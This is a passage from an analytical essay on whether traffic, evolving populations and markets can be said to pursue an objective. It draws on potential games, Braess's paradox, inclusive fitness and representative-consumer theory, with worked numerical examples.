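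Some genes in flowering plants are an exception. Mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply it with energy, have their own genes, which usually pass to the next generation through seeds but not through pollen. Suppose that a plant makes 10 seeds and its pollen fathers 10 more on other plants. A gene in the nucleus gets into half of the 20 seeds on average, or 10. A mitochondrial gene gets into the 10 seeds that the plant itself makes.

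If the plant stops making pollen and uses the saved resources to make 12 seeds, the mitochondrial gene gets into all 12, but the nuclear gene gets into only 6. Some mitochondrial genes do make plants male-sterile. We can describe sterility as a goal of those genes, but calling it a goal of the plant would be misleading.

Wilson, reviewing Okasha's book *Agents and Goals in Evolution* under the same title, explains that Okasha also distinguishes two ways biologists talk about agents. Type 1 agential thinking treats the products of natural selection as agents, for example when we say that a cactus grows spines to protect itself. Type 2 treats natural selection itself as an agent, for example when we say that Mother Nature chose spines for the cactus. Okasha thinks that the first type is justified where there is unity of purpose, but that the second often leads to confusion, partly because there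 is no general theoretical reason to believe that natural selection maximises fitness.

A process can therefore produce agents without being an agent itself. Hubinger and colleagues make a related point about people, who may decide not to have children even though evolution shaped their brains by selecting for reproduction. Similarly, competition may eliminate firms that pursue profit badly, but the surviving firms' aims are not the market's.

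The traffic on the two roads lacks unity of purpose, because each driver who joins a road delays the others on it. The traffic still minimises z, so a system can minimise an objective even when its parts have conflicting interests. Okasha's condition concerns only whether we should also treat the whole system as an agent.

Okasha's condition and List and Pettit's can give different answers about the same group. Procedures can unify a court or a firm even if the judges don't share a fate or the employees compete for the same promotion. Okasha is more cautious about groups and accepts them as agents only when they closely resemble a single organism. But he is discussing biological agents, so his view is compatible with the claim that a firm could be an agent of another kind.

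Gardner (2019), in *The agent concept is a scientific tool*, objects that Okasha pays too little attention to how biologists use the idea of an agent. Biologists who study population cycles sometimes treat the number of rabbits as a complex number, though nobody thinks a real population can include an imaginary number of rabbits. Gardner thinks we should likewise judge the idea of an agent by whether it helps scientists form and test hypotheses. A biologist who wants to predict a trait can ask which version of it would be best, and "best" makes sense only if we say for whom and for what goal. The biologist can ask this without believing that any real trait is at its best.

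Their disagreement is clearest for groups of genetically identical members. Okasha uses an old distinction between a fleet herd and a herd of fleet individuals. He says that if the members of such a group run fast for reasons unrelated to group life, speed is an adaptation of the individuals and not of the group. Gardner replies that the interests of the individual and the group coincide exactly here, so both descriptions give the same predictions and are valid. For example, we can describe a white blood cell that engulfs a bacterium as pursuing its own genetic interests or as part of the body's response to infection.

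This is a good argument for letting biologists choose whichever description they find useful. It can't show that the group or the cell has a preference, because Gardner doesn't claim that either does. He also accepts a restriction much like Okasha's, that theory justifies treating a group as an agent only if there is little or no natural selection among its members, which is roughly when the members share a fate. He and Okasha would therefore often agree about which groups to treat as agents, but for different reasons.

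### People have parts too

A person can want a drink even though none of their trillions of cells wants one. If traffic can't have a preference because each driver responds only to local conditions, it seems a person can't have one either, since each neuron responds only to the signals that reach it.

Ismael answers that every complex system looks like this in enough detail, including governments and armies. Systems differ at a middle level of detail, where we can see whether a system brings its information together and uses it to guide the whole. Neuroscientists may never find a single place in the brain where this happens, but that wouldn't show that people lack a unified picture of their surroundings. This is a good reply, but it means that unintelligent parts count against neither people nor traffic, so the case against traffic has to rest on its lack of anything like such a picture.

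The objection that unity comes in degrees is harder to answer. People can want to smoke and also want to stop, and some prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Wilson points out that we ordinarily treat people as agents despite a lot of this disorder, and stop doing so only in extreme cases. We could be equally tolerant of the male-sterile plant and say that it puts up with what its mitochondrial genes do. But if unity is a matter of degree, Wilson argues, it is less clear how we can use it to decide when to start or stop treating something as an agent.

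Ismael's distinction is also a matter of degree. Only a small part of what a person does passes through anything like the map, and the heart and the immune system mostly run without it. She describes a spectrum from free markets and termite colonies to a bureaucracy whose central office tries to regulate every activity. Most organisations fall somewhere between.

This weakens any claim that there is a sharp boundary between agents and everything else, but it doesn't follow that every system has at least a little unity. We can use the two roads to see what adding some unity would take. Suppose a city council measures the traffic every week and sets tolls to make drivers as well off as possible, returning the toll money to them equally. If the council had no other incentives, it would put a toll worth half a minute on the second road, which would move the traffic to x1 = 19/6, where total travel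 time is lowest.

Suppose the national government promises the refund from the earlier example, worth an hour's driving to every driver if x1 stays below 2. The council could put a toll worth slightly more than 3 minutes on the first road, so that x1 settles just below 2. Total travel time would rise from about 25 to about 29, but the refunds would be worth 300 on the same scale.

Roads with a council therefore respond to the consequences of the split, as the ship responds to news about its destination. We would naturally say that only the council has a preference and that it controls the traffic. Ismael might disagree, because she thinks we can't separate a controller from what it controls when each continually affects the other. On her view, the council, the drivers and the roads might together form one self-governing system. But that system's objective would be the drivers' welfare, and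 it would accept a higher z to achieve it.

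## When the behaviour of many parts can be described by one objective

We can ask whether traffic prefers a low z only because z exists. Many decentralised systems have no such quantity, and game theorists have worked out which ones do.

A game, in their sense, is any situation in which each player picks an action and gets a payoff that depends on everyone's actions. A *potential function* φ gives each combination of actions a number. Whenever a single player switches, φ changes by exactly as much as that player's payoff u. If player i switches from a to a′ while the others keep doing b, then

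φ(a′, b) − φ(a, b) = uᵢ(a′, b) − uᵢ(a, b)

The same φ has to work for every player and every switch. A game that has one is an *exact potential game*.

In 1973 the economist Robert Rosenthal identified a large family of these games, called congestion games. Players choose among shared resources such as roads, and the cost of a resource depends only on how many players use it. Rosenthal's potential adds up the cost to the first user, the second user and so on, and z is built the same way. Because travel time is a cost, drivers lower this potential instead of raising it. In 1996 Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley gave the general definition and showed that every exact potential game is equivalent to a congestion game.

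### The four-step test

Suppose players switch strategies one at a time until everyone is back where they started. A potential would return to its old value, so the switching players' gains must add up to zero. The lecture slides *Potential Games* (Yildiz, 2024) also give the converse, that a game has a potential if the gains add up to zero around every such loop. It is enough to check four-step loops, in which two players each switch and then switch back.

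In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. Player 1 wins 1 from player 2 if the coins match, and loses 1 if they don't. If both start with heads, player 2 gains 2 by switching to tails, and player 1 then gains 2 by doing the same. Player 2 now gains 2 by switching back to heads, and player 1 gains 2 by following, which returns both players to heads. The gains add up to 8, so a potential would have to rise by 8 and still end where it began, which is impossible, so matching pennies has no potential.

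The prisoner's dilemma passes the test. Two players each cooperate or defect, with these payoffs:

| Outcome | Player 1 gets | Player 2 gets | Potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Only player 1 defects | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| Both defect | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Only player 2 defects | 0 | 5 | 2 |

If we go down the table and back to the top, the switching player's gains are +2, +1, −1 and −2, which add up to zero. The choice to set the potential to 0 at mutual cooperation is arbitrary, but the differences in potential between outcomes are fixed.

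The potential is highest when both players defect, which is where two self-interested players end up, even though both prefer mutual cooperation. Their combined payoff falls from 6 to 5 to 2 as the potential rises from 0 to 2 to 3.

### Braess's paradox

The mathematician Dietrich Braess published an example in 1968 in which the same thing happens on a road network. In a common version, 4,000 drivers travel from Start to End through either A or B. The roads from Start to A and from B to End are narrow, and each takes (number of drivers on it)/100 minutes. The roads from A to End and from Start to B are wide and always take 45 minutes.

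With 2,000 drivers on each route, every trip takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes, and nobody gains by changing.

Now the city opens a shortcut from A to B that takes no time at all. The first driver to use it takes both narrow links and needs only about 40 minutes. Others follow, because a narrow link takes 40 minutes even with all 4,000 drivers on it, and the alternative takes 45. So everyone drives from Start to A to B to End, and each trip takes 80 minutes. A driver who went back to an old route would need 85.

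| | Without the shortcut | With the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers on each narrow link | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| Minutes per trip | 65 | 80 |
| Total driver-minutes | 260,000 | 320,000 |
| Potential | 220,000 | 160,000 |

The potential is again the sum of the areas under the links' travel-time curves. Without the shortcut, each narrow link contributes 2,000²/200 = 20,000 and each wide link contributes 45 × 2,000 = 90,000. With the shortcut, each narrow link contributes 4,000²/200 = 80,000, and the wide links are empty and contribute nothing.

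A new free road cannot raise the lowest possible potential, because every old traffic pattern remains available with the same potential. If we treated a low potential as the traffic's preference, we would have to say that no new free road can harm the traffic, even this one, which makes every driver's trip 15 minutes longer.

There is no general limit to how bad the equilibrium can be. Sadler, in *Environmental Networks*, considers two roads. The first always takes an hour, and the second takes xᵏ hours when a share x of the drivers use it. The second road is never slower, so everyone takes it and spends an hour. If k is 100, sending about 4.5% of the drivers down the first road would cut the average trip to just over 3 minutes. Yet the potential is lower when everyone takes the second road than when the drivers are split this way.

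### Games that partly have an objective

Potentials depend on a kind of symmetry between the parts. In Beckmann, McGuire and Winsten's formula, each road's travel time depends only on its own traffic. Nagurney (2003), in *Influence of Beckmann, McGuire, and Winsten's Studies in the Economics of Transportation*, explains that Stella Dafermos relaxed this in the early 1970s by letting roads affect each other's travel times, provided that each affects the other in the same way. This symmetry is implausible where a side road gives way to a main road, because traffic on the main road delays the side road much more than the reverse. Drivers on such a network can still reach an equilibrium, but researchers generally can't find it by minimising one function and have used other mathematics for these cases since about 1980.

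Yildiz points out that price competition between firms has a potential function if demand is linear and symmetric. With two firms, symmetry means that raising either firm's price by a given amount adds the same number of sales to the other.

*Flows and Decompositions of Games* (Candogan, Menache and colleagues, 2010) gives formulas from which we can count the conditions a game must meet to have an exact potential. A game with two players and two actions each has eight payoffs, which must satisfy one equation. With ten actions each, there are 200 payoffs and 81 independent equations. With ten players and two actions each, there are 10,240 payoffs and 4,097 independent equations. A game is therefore very unlikely to have an exact potential unless something about the situation, such as congestion, makes these equations hold.

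But a game can also come close. Candogan and colleagues draw a dot for each combination of actions and a line between any two dots that differ in one player's action. On each line they write what the switching player gains. They treat these numbers as a flow, and prove that any game splits in exactly one way into three parts:

- a *potential* part, in which all the gains are differences in a single function;
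- a cyclic part, which they call *harmonic*, in which the gains circulate and as much flows into each dot as out of it;
- a *nonstrategic* part, made up of payoffs that depend only on what the other players do, and so give nobody a reason to switch.

The incentives in matching pennies are entirely cyclic, and those in the prisoner's dilemma have no cyclic part.

Doubling player 1's payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma gives a game in between. The gains around the loop become +4, +1, −2 and −2, which add up to 1. Because there is only one loop, the cyclic part is this total spread evenly over the four steps, or 0.25 per step. The remaining gains (3.75, 0.75, −2.25 and −2.25) add up to zero, so they have a potential.

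*Characterizing the Convergence of Game Dynamics via Potentialness* (Bichler, Mertikopoulos and colleagues, 2025) turns this into a score from 0 to 1. The score is the size of the potential part divided by the sum of the sizes of the potential and cyclic parts, where size is the square root of the sum of squares. Matching pennies scores 0 and the prisoner's dilemma scores 1. The doubled game scores 4.97/(4.97 + 0.5), or about 0.91.

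The doubled game also shows a weakness in the score. In most utility theory, doubling all of someone's utilities doesn't change what they want or do. Player 1 would make the same choices as before, but the score has dropped from 1 to 0.91. The score is therefore meaningful only when the players' gains are measured in a common unit, such as minutes or money.

We can avoid this problem by requiring only that the function rise, by any amount, whenever the switching player gains. The old values 0, 2 and 3 still do this in the doubled game. Such functions are also much more common. In a game with two players and two actions each, if each of the four gains is equally likely to be positive or negative, the profitable switches form a loop in only 2 cases out of 16. The other 14 have such a function. Matching pennies doesn't, because every step of its loop is profitable.

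The score helps to predict behaviour. Bichler and colleagues generated a million random games of each size and found that the average score fell as they added players or actions. They then let a standard learning algorithm play games that had at least one stable combination of actions, in which any player who changed action alone would do worse. The algorithm rarely settled in games scoring below 0.4 and usually settled in games scoring above 0.6, though results varied a lot among games with similar scores.

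They found a similar pattern in auctions where even the losers pay their bids. If bidders know how much the prize is worth to each other, the score is low and the algorithm doesn't settle. If they know only their own valuations, the score rises and the algorithm settles. Whether a market's behaviour resembles the pursuit of one objective can therefore depend on its rules and on what its participants know.

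### Conley's theorem

In the 1970s the mathematician Charles Conley proved a theorem that seems to give nearly every system an objective. It applies to any system whose state changes continuously, by a fixed rule, within a *compact* space (roughly, one that is bounded and includes its edges). The set of all ways to split a fixed amount of traffic is one such space.

Every system of this kind has a continuous function of its state that never increases over time. The function strictly decreases except on *chain-recurrent* motion, and it is constant on any connected stretch of such motion. A state is chain recurrent if the system could return to it with the help of occasional nudges, however small the nudges must be and however long the system must run between them.

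For a system that settles down, such as a cup of coffee cooling in a room, there is a function that falls until the system comes to rest. But the theorem gives no information about a system that keeps cycling. Suppose two large populations play matching pennies repeatedly, and in each population the action with the higher current payoff becomes more common. In the usual model of this process, replicator dynamics, the shares of heads and tails cycle. Bichler and colleagues note that this model never converges in a harmonic game, and instead keeps returning close to where it started. Every state of the matching pennies model is chain recurrent, so Conley's function has the same value everywhere, like a utility function that is always zero.

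Even where Conley's function falls, its existence is weak evidence of an objective, because we knew beforehand that such a function would exist. To construct it, we need in general to know where the system goes from each state. A potential can be more informative because we can often calculate it from the incentives alone, as we can calculate z from the roads before anyone has driven on them.

### Whether natural selection climbs

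In 1932 the geneticist Sewall Wright pictured evolution as a landscape. Each point on the map is a possible make-up of a population, the height is the population's average fitness, and natural selection pushes the population uphill. (Fitness here is the expected number of offspring.)

A population can accurately be described as increasing its average fitness when each type's fitness is fixed. Suppose organisms reproduce by copying themselves, and half leave 1.2 offspring on average while the other half leave 1.0. Average fitness is 1.1. In the next generation, the fitter type makes up 0.6/1.1, or about 54.5%, of the population, and average fitness rises to about 1.109.

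In 1930, the statistician and biologist Ronald Fisher stated what he called the fundamental theorem of natural selection. For organisms that copy themselves, it implies that selection raises average fitness by the variance in fitness divided by the average. Here that is 0.01/1.1, or about 0.009, which matches the rise we just found. Since a variance is never negative, people thought Fisher had proved that average fitness can't fall.

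That reading is wrong. On the modern interpretation, the theorem describes what would happen to average fitness if the environment stayed fixed (Paternotte 2020, *Social evolution and the individual-as-maximising-agent analogy*). But selection changes the environment, because an organism's environment includes the rest of the population.

We can see the difference by treating the payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma as numbers of offspring. Suppose half the population cooperates, half defects, and individuals meet in random pairs. Cooperators average 1.5 offspring and defectors average 3, so cooperators make up only a third of the next generation.

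| Population | Average fitness |
|---|---|
| Half cooperate | 2.25 |
| A third cooperate, each type keeping its old fitness | 2.50 |
| A third cooperate, each type having its new fitness | 1.89 |

Fisher's theorem covers the rise in average fitness from 2.25 to 2.50, which equals the variance in fitness divided by the average (0.5625/2.25 = 0.25). But both types now meet fewer cooperators, which lowers average fitness by more than selection raised it. In Wright's picture, the landscape sinks faster than the population climbs. Average fitness will continue to fall until everyone defects and it reaches 1.

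Selection does increase a quantity in this example. If d is the share of defectors, a defector's advantage over a cooperator is 2 − d. Adding up this advantage from 0 to d gives 2d − d²/2, which rises from about 0.88 to 1.11 in the first generation. This function is built in the same way as z, and it doesn't measure anyone's success. With three types that beat each other as in rock-paper-scissors, there may be no such function, since Candogan and colleagues class that game as harmonic.

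Inheritance can also prevent a population from coming to consist only of the fittest type. This happens when the fittest individuals carry two different versions of a gene, because some of their offspring will inherit two copies of the same version. According to Wilson, Okasha thinks, for reasons like these, that biologists who expect organisms to be well adapted must defend that expectation with evidence, not a general theory.

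### Whether individuals maximise

A population can become worse off while each of its members does as well as it can. Paternotte therefore separates the claim that natural selection maximises something from the claim that it produces individuals who behave as if they were maximising something.

*Inclusive fitness* is the usual candidate for what individuals maximise. It is an individual's own fitness plus the fitness of its partners, weighted by how closely related they are to it. Suppose an altruist loses c units of fitness to give its partner b units. In the simplest models, altruism spreads if r·b > c, where the relatedness r measures how much more likely an altruist is than a selfish individual to have an altruistic partner. This condition is called Hamilton's rule, after the biologist William Hamilton.

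The biologist Alan Grafen tried to show that the claim holds generally. He proved links between a population being at equilibrium and its members solving an optimisation problem, and showed that inclusive fitness approximately serves as the quantity they maximise. His result for social behaviour requires that individuals' effects on one another's fitness add together. Laurent Lehmann and François Rousset replied that many different quantities could serve the same role.

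Okasha and the philosopher Johannes Martens started from particular games instead. Their method has three steps:

1. Work out which behaviour natural selection favours.
2. Choose a utility function and work out what rational players with that utility would do.
3. Check whether the two answers agree under the same conditions.

When fitness effects are additive, the behaviour can be described as maximising inclusive fitness. Mutual altruism is a stable choice for players who maximise inclusive fitness exactly when r·b > c, where r is the relatedness between the players, b is the fitness the recipient gains and c is the fitness the altruist loses.

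Describing individuals as maximising inclusive fitness can fail when two altruists who meet each get an extra benefit d. Suppose an altruist gives its partner b = 4 at a cost to itself of c = 3, with d = 0.8 and relatedness r = 1/2. In a population that is almost entirely altruistic, an altruist's fitness is 4 − 3 + 0.8 = 1.8. A rare selfish individual gets 4 from an altruistic partner but meets one only half the time, so its fitness is 2, and selfishness spreads. But with an altruistic partner, inclusive fitness is 1.8 + 0.9 = 2.7 for an altruist and 4 − 1.5 = 2.5 for a selfish individual, so an individual maximising inclusive fitness would stay altruistic even though selection favours selfishness.

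A utility function that Okasha and Martens took from an older paper by Grafen gives the right answer. It is a weighted average of the individual's actual fitness, with weight 1 − r, and the fitness the individual would have had if its partner had acted the same way, with weight r. With an altruistic partner, the function's value is 1.8 for altruism and 2 for selfishness.

Paternotte shows that Grafen's function works for every game with two players and two actions, but gives a counterexample with three actions. Types A and B cooperate, A more than B, and type S doesn't. With Grafen's utilities, neither of two A players ever gains by switching, whatever their relatedness r. But natural selection favours A only when A is common enough, and how common depends on r. I find the example less decisive than Paternotte does.

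Under Paternotte's formulas, A never needs to be more than half the population to spread, so a population that is almost entirely A is stable at any relatedness, as the rational analysis predicts. Any mismatch between the formulas and that analysis would have to be in how common A must be before it can spread.

A version of Hamilton's rule holds without restrictive assumptions. It replaces b and c with B and C, which are statistics measuring how well an individual's fitness can be predicted from its partner's genes and from its own. Okasha objects that the individual doesn't control B and C, so they are poor candidates for what it is trying to maximise. Paternotte replies that Grafen's function also contains a population statistic, r. That is fair, but it is as much a problem for both functions as a defence of either. We also can't calculate B and C until we know how fitness turned out, which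 brings the general rule closer to an objective chosen to fit the results.

### From a potential to a preference

An exact potential supports part of the claim that a system has a preference. Candogan and colleagues point out that a potential game has the same equilibria as a game in which every player's payoff is the potential. We therefore couldn't tell the players from a team with a single aim by looking only at the equilibria. A potential also rules out loops of profitable switches, as a consistent preference must rule out loops among the options it ranks.

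Such a team can still get stuck. In the earlier example of two people who each choose 0 or 1, their shared payoff is itself a potential. They may both stay at 0, where the payoff is 1, although it would be 2 if they both switched to 1. We can use the potential to identify which single switches are profitable, but a system that changes by single switches may never reach the potential's highest value.

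A potential also leaves out everything in the nonstrategic part of a game. Suppose someone pays each player in the prisoner's dilemma 5 whenever the other player defects. Mutual cooperation still gives each player 3, but mutual defection now gives each 6 instead of 1. Neither player can affect their own bonus, so the gains from switching, and therefore the potential, are unchanged. Self-interested players defect in both games, even though mutual defection is worse for both than cooperation in the original game and the best outcome for both in the new one.

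Candogan and colleagues prove that, for any game that has at least one equilibrium in which nobody chooses at random, we can change the game's nonstrategic part so that these equilibria are exactly the outcomes in which nobody can be made better off without making someone else worse off.

If the two players could sign a binding agreement before they act, they would presumably agree to cooperate in the original game, which gives the lowest potential, and to defect in the game with bonuses, which gives the highest. Both games have the same potential function, so it can't represent what the pair prefers when they choose together.

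## Whether a market behaves like a single consumer

Economists who give a whole market one objective usually imagine a single buyer whose purchases, at any prices, equal the total purchases of all the real buyers. This buyer is the *representative consumer*, and its utility function is the market's as-if objective. Economists rarely use a potential function for this purpose. Even if the representative consumer's utility function fits total purchases perfectly, we can still ask whose preferences it describes.

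*Revealed Preference and Aggregation* (Cherchye, Crawford and colleagues, 2015) distinguishes two kinds of representative consumer. A *positive* representative consumer only has to predict what people buy in total, while a *normative* one must also have preferences that can be used to measure those people's welfare. The economist Terence Gorman called the positive version "rather an odd chap", as likely as not to be "radiantly happy when those he represents are miserable".

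### Gorman's conditions

Suppose half the people in a town want only bread, the other half want only milk, and each half has 100 to spend. If we move 10 from the bread people to the milk people, the town spends 10 less on bread and 10 more on milk. But prices and total income are the same, so a single consumer would have no reason to change what they buy.

Gorman showed in 1953 that moving money between people leaves total demand unchanged only if everyone, rich or poor, would spend an extra pound in the same way. Economists state this condition using *Engel curves*, which plot how much of a good someone buys against their income at fixed prices. Each curve must be a straight line, and its slope for a given good must be the same for everyone. Tastes can still differ a little, so one person might always buy five more loaves than another. Under these conditions, a normative representative consumer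 exists too. However, Sandomirskiy and Ushchev (2024), in *The geometry of consumer preference aggregation*, say it is fair to conclude that Gorman's representative "almost never exists".

They get further by letting the representative's preferences depend on who has the money. They assume that each person's preferences are *homothetic*, which means that the share of income someone spends on each good depends on prices but not on how rich they are. With incomes fixed, some single consumer then matches the total at all prices. To find this consumer, we write down what it costs each person to reach a given level of satisfaction, take logarithms, and average them, giving more weight to people with higher incomes. In the town, the cost is proportional to the price of bread, b, for one half and to the price of milk, m, for the other. The average is

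½·log b + ½·log m = log √(b·m),

which belongs to someone who always spends half their income on each good.

So the town buys exactly what a person with this taste would buy, although nobody in the town has it. It would buy the same amounts if everybody had it. Suppose the price of bread halves. If everyone splits their spending equally between bread and milk, each person gains as much as from a 41% rise in income. In the divided town, the bread people gain as much as if their income had doubled and the milk people gain nothing, so the total gain is worth 50% of the town's income. We can't tell from total purchases which case we are in. Sandomirskiy and Ushchev show that the representative consumer always gives the lowest estimate of the real gain, and suggest this may be why recent studies have found surprisingly small gains from international trade.

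### Consistent shoppers and inconsistent totals

Without homothetic preferences, total demand may not match any single consumer's, even if incomes stay fixed. Suppose Ann and Ben have 6 each to spend. Ann buys milk until she has three pints and spends the rest on bread. Ben buys bread until he has three loaves and spends the rest on milk.

| | Bread costs 1, milk costs 2 | Bread costs 2, milk costs 1 |
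|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0 loaves, 3 pints | 1.5 loaves, 3 pints |
| Ben | 3 loaves, 1.5 pints | 3 loaves, 0 pints |
| Total | 3 loaves, 4.5 pints | 4.5 loaves, 3 pints |

At each set of prices, the total that Ann and Ben buy costs 12, and the other total would have cost only 10.5. Together they choose each total over the other, so their combined purchases are inconsistent, like the earlier shopper's purchases of bread and milk, even though Ann and Ben are each consistent individually.

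In the early 1970s Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu proved how little consistency we can count on in a total. Kirman (1992), in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?*, explains their result for an economy in which people earn money by selling goods they already own. A person's excess demand for a good is the amount they want minus the amount they have. Three properties of individual excess demand carry over to the total:

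- continuity, so that small price changes have small effects;
- Walras's law, which says that the total value of excess demand is zero, because people spend exactly what they earn;
- homogeneity, which means that only relative prices matter, so doubling every price changes nothing.

No other properties carry over from individual consumers to the market. Debreu showed that for any function of prices with the properties that do carry over, we can invent a set of consumers with ordinary textbook preferences whose total excess demand equals that function, except at prices very close to zero.

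Assuming that people are alike doesn't help. Kirman and Koch found that the result still holds when everyone has identical preferences and nearly the same income. Mantel found that it also holds for homothetic preferences, so Sandomirskiy and Ushchev's representative consumer depends on incomes staying fixed when prices change.

However, the theorem concerns which totals are possible, not which are likely. Kirman also describes work by Werner Hildenbrand and Jean-Michel Grandmont in which variety among consumers makes the total better behaved. In Grandmont's example, people's tastes are so spread out that total demand is orderly even if nobody maximises anything, as long as everyone stays within their budget. As tastes spread out further, total demand approaches that of a single textbook consumer. This makes it hard to infer a preference from orderly behaviour, because neither the market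 nor its members need have one here.

### Averaging people's utilities

Economists often skip total demand and simply write down a utility function for the representative, usually one of the same type that they would use for a person. Jackson and Yariv (2018), in *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents*, examined when this is legitimate. They write V(x; a) for the utility of someone who gets x, where a describes the person, for example how patient they are or how much they dislike risk. A representative exists if we can find weights λᵢ that add up to 1, and a description ā, such that

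Σ λᵢ·V(xᵢ; aᵢ) = V(Σ λᵢ·xᵢ; ā)

however we share things out. In words, the average of people's utilities must equal the representative's utility from the average share.

They prove that this happens only if V(x; a) = c·x + h(a), where c is the same for everyone, so an extra unit must be worth the same to everybody, however much they already have. To see why other functions fail, suppose two people both have the utility √x. If one gets 0 and the other gets 4, their average utility is 1. If both get 2, it is about 1.41. The average share is 2 in both cases, so the representative's utility can't match both averages. But economists almost never use utilities that are linear in this way, because a person with such a utility wouldn't mind risk at all.

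The restriction is weaker when everyone shares the same x, as with a public park. Then V must have the form h(a)·f(x) + g(x), which still excludes most of the usual functions. One common family gives each person a constant level of risk aversion, between 0 and 1 in Jackson and Yariv's example. If two people with levels 0.2 and 0.8 are weighted equally, then by their formula the average utility has a risk aversion of 0.5 when x is 1 but only about 0.24 when x is 100. The average isn't in the family because its risk aversion changes with x.

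This definition is demanding because the representative has to come from the same family as the people, and its utility has to track theirs for every way of sharing. The town with bread people and milk people doesn't meet it, although a single consumer predicts the town's purchases perfectly. The theorem is therefore a good reason not to treat a representative's patience or risk aversion as the public's, but it doesn't show that total purchases never match those of a single consumer.

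### A representative that everyone disagrees with

Kirman argues that even if total demand matches that of a single consumer at all prices and incomes, this representative consumer may prefer situation A to situation B when every real person prefers B to A. He credits the first numerical example to Michael Jerison, who wrote it in 1984 and published the paper as Jerison (2023), *Social welfare and the unrepresentative representative consumer*. In the example, two people receive fixed shares of total income. The representative consumer prefers the basket it buys in A, but both real people prefer what they buy in B.

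Kirman illustrates this with a diagram in which the representative's preferences differ greatly from those of the two people. Jerison (1997), in *Nonrepresentative Representative Consumers*, objects that the representative in the diagram matches total purchases only in the two situations drawn. His own examples require a match in every situation, which makes it harder to produce a disagreement between the representative and the people it represents. In the 1984 example, a payment of less than 0.5% of total income would have removed the disagreement.

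The representative can disagree with the consumers it represents, even though its choices are just theirs added up. If everyone prefers B to A, nobody could have afforded their B basket in situation A, or they would have bought it. The total B basket therefore cost more than total income in A, so the representative couldn't have afforded it either. This means its choice in A doesn't directly show that it prefers A to B.

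Instead, we infer the preference for A over B from a chain of choices, such as A over C and C over B. By the same reasoning, at least one real person must agree with each choice, but it needn't be the same person each time. For example, moving from A to C might make Ann worse off by 1 and Ben better off by 3, and moving from C to B might make Ann better off by 3 and Ben worse off by 1. The representative dislikes both moves, yet together they leave Ann and Ben each better off by 2.

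Jerison then looked for a case where the representative consumer and the real consumers disagree by a large amount. In the example, two consumers have equal incomes, and the price of one good doubles. To be as well off as before, each of them needs 75% more income, but the representative needs only 12% more. The real consumers therefore need 56% more income than the representative does (1.75/1.12 ≈ 1.56). If the government raised both incomes by 40%, the representative would be better off than before the price rise, but both real consumers would be worse off.

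The gap comes from the way compensation builds up as the price rises:

1. For each small rise in the price, a consumer needs extra income equal to the rise times the amount they buy. The representative's compensation adds up these amounts using the average purchases of the two people.
2. The two people would both need 75% more by the end, but they need different amounts on the way. When the price has risen by half, one needs 38.7% more and the other 37.5%. Because their incomes are always equal, no payment can keep both of them exactly as well off as before.
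3. The representative's compensation is soon slightly too small for one of them. Jerison chose preferences such that people who fall even a little below their original level of satisfaction buy much less of the good.
4. This brings down average purchases, so the representative's compensation grows more slowly. It becomes too small for the other person as well, who also cuts back.

Jerison acknowledges that these preferences are strange. In a later version of *Nonrepresentative Representative Consumers*, Jerison (2006) adds that a gap this large requires a *Giffen good*, one that the representative consumer buys more of when its price rises. He argues that the gaps in most macroeconomic uses are probably small.

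We can check this for a representative that spends half its income on each of two goods, when one price doubles. The representative needs 41% more income to stay as well off. The real consumers need at most 50% more between them, because that would let them buy exactly what they bought before. The total income they need can therefore be at most about 6% higher than the representative's (1.5/1.414). Jerison also tried representatives of the kind macroeconomists use to compare slow and fast economic growth, and the largest gaps he found were about 2% and 3.4%.

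For an economist estimating the cost of a tax, an error of 3% may not matter. But Jerison also says that for every smooth utility function, there is some group of people whose total demand it generates but who all rank some pair of situations differently from the way it does. A group of identical people with that utility function would produce the same kind of total demand and rank every pair as the function does. So total demand alone, however much of it we observe, can't show that anyone shares the representative's preferences.

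### When someone manages the incomes

There is a case in which the representative does speak for something. Samuelson (1956), in *Social Indifference Curves*, considered a society that always redistributes income in the best way, and used a family as a parable for it. Varian (1981), in *Social Indifference Curves and Aggregate Demand*, gives a short proof of Samuelson's result and extends it to governments that use taxes and other tools instead of simple transfers. The main idea is as follows:

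1. Choose a fixed measure of social welfare. For any total basket X, let U(X) be the highest welfare that the government can achieve by dividing X among the people.
2. Suppose that the government always divides things in this best way and that society always picks the best total basket it can afford.
3. If society picks X when it could have afforded Y, then U(X) is at least as high as U(Y).
4. Total choices therefore can't go round in a circle in the way that Ann and Ben's did. They look like the choices of one consumer whose utility function is U.

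Varian also needs a condition on the curvature of U, which holds for ordinary welfare measures if the government's tools are flexible enough. He shows that we can then recover U, up to the choice of scale, from a full record of total demand. The representative consumer is a normative one, with the government's preferences.

Even if the people and their tastes stay the same, the single consumer that the town resembles depends on the government's aim. Suppose the town has 200 to spend, bread costs 1 and milk costs 2. A government maximising loaves times pints will give 100 to each half of the town, which then buys 100 loaves and 50 pints. A government maximising whichever amount is smaller will give about 67 to the bread people and 133 to the milk people, and the town then buys about 67 of each. In both cases, the town's total purchases match those of a single consumer at all prices.

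Using U to judge a new policy requires two assumptions that Varian calls "somewhat heroic": that the government still accepts the welfare measure it used when we collected the data, and that it will carry out the redistribution the measure requires. He still thinks it plausible that governments do roughly this, since they redistribute when prices change, and with some consistency.

The argument doesn't work in reverse. Jerison shows that total demand can match a single consumer's even if the distribution of income isn't the best one by any measure of social welfare. So if a market acts like one consumer, that isn't evidence that anyone is managing it, for the public good or otherwise.

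### How many representatives the data require

Some economists replace the single representative consumer with a few, for example one for each type of household. *Aggregation without the aggravation?* (Cherchye, Crawford and colleagues, 2012) tested whether this is realistic, using a survey of 342 Spanish couples, with or without children. The survey recorded what they spent on 15 kinds of goods and services in each of five quarters.

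When tested separately, 326 of the 342 households made choices consistent with maximising some utility function. One representative consumer could stand for all 326, however income was distributed, only if some set of utility functions fit every household's purchases and made an extra unit of income worth the same to every household in any given quarter. No such set exists for these data.

Next they sorted the households into 52 groups by age, schooling, household size and number of children. All 34 groups with more than one household failed the test, even the groups of two. Finally they used an algorithm to find the fewest groups that would all pass, regardless of what the households in them had in common. The minimum was between 90 and 103 groups, with about three households in each on average and 19 in the largest.

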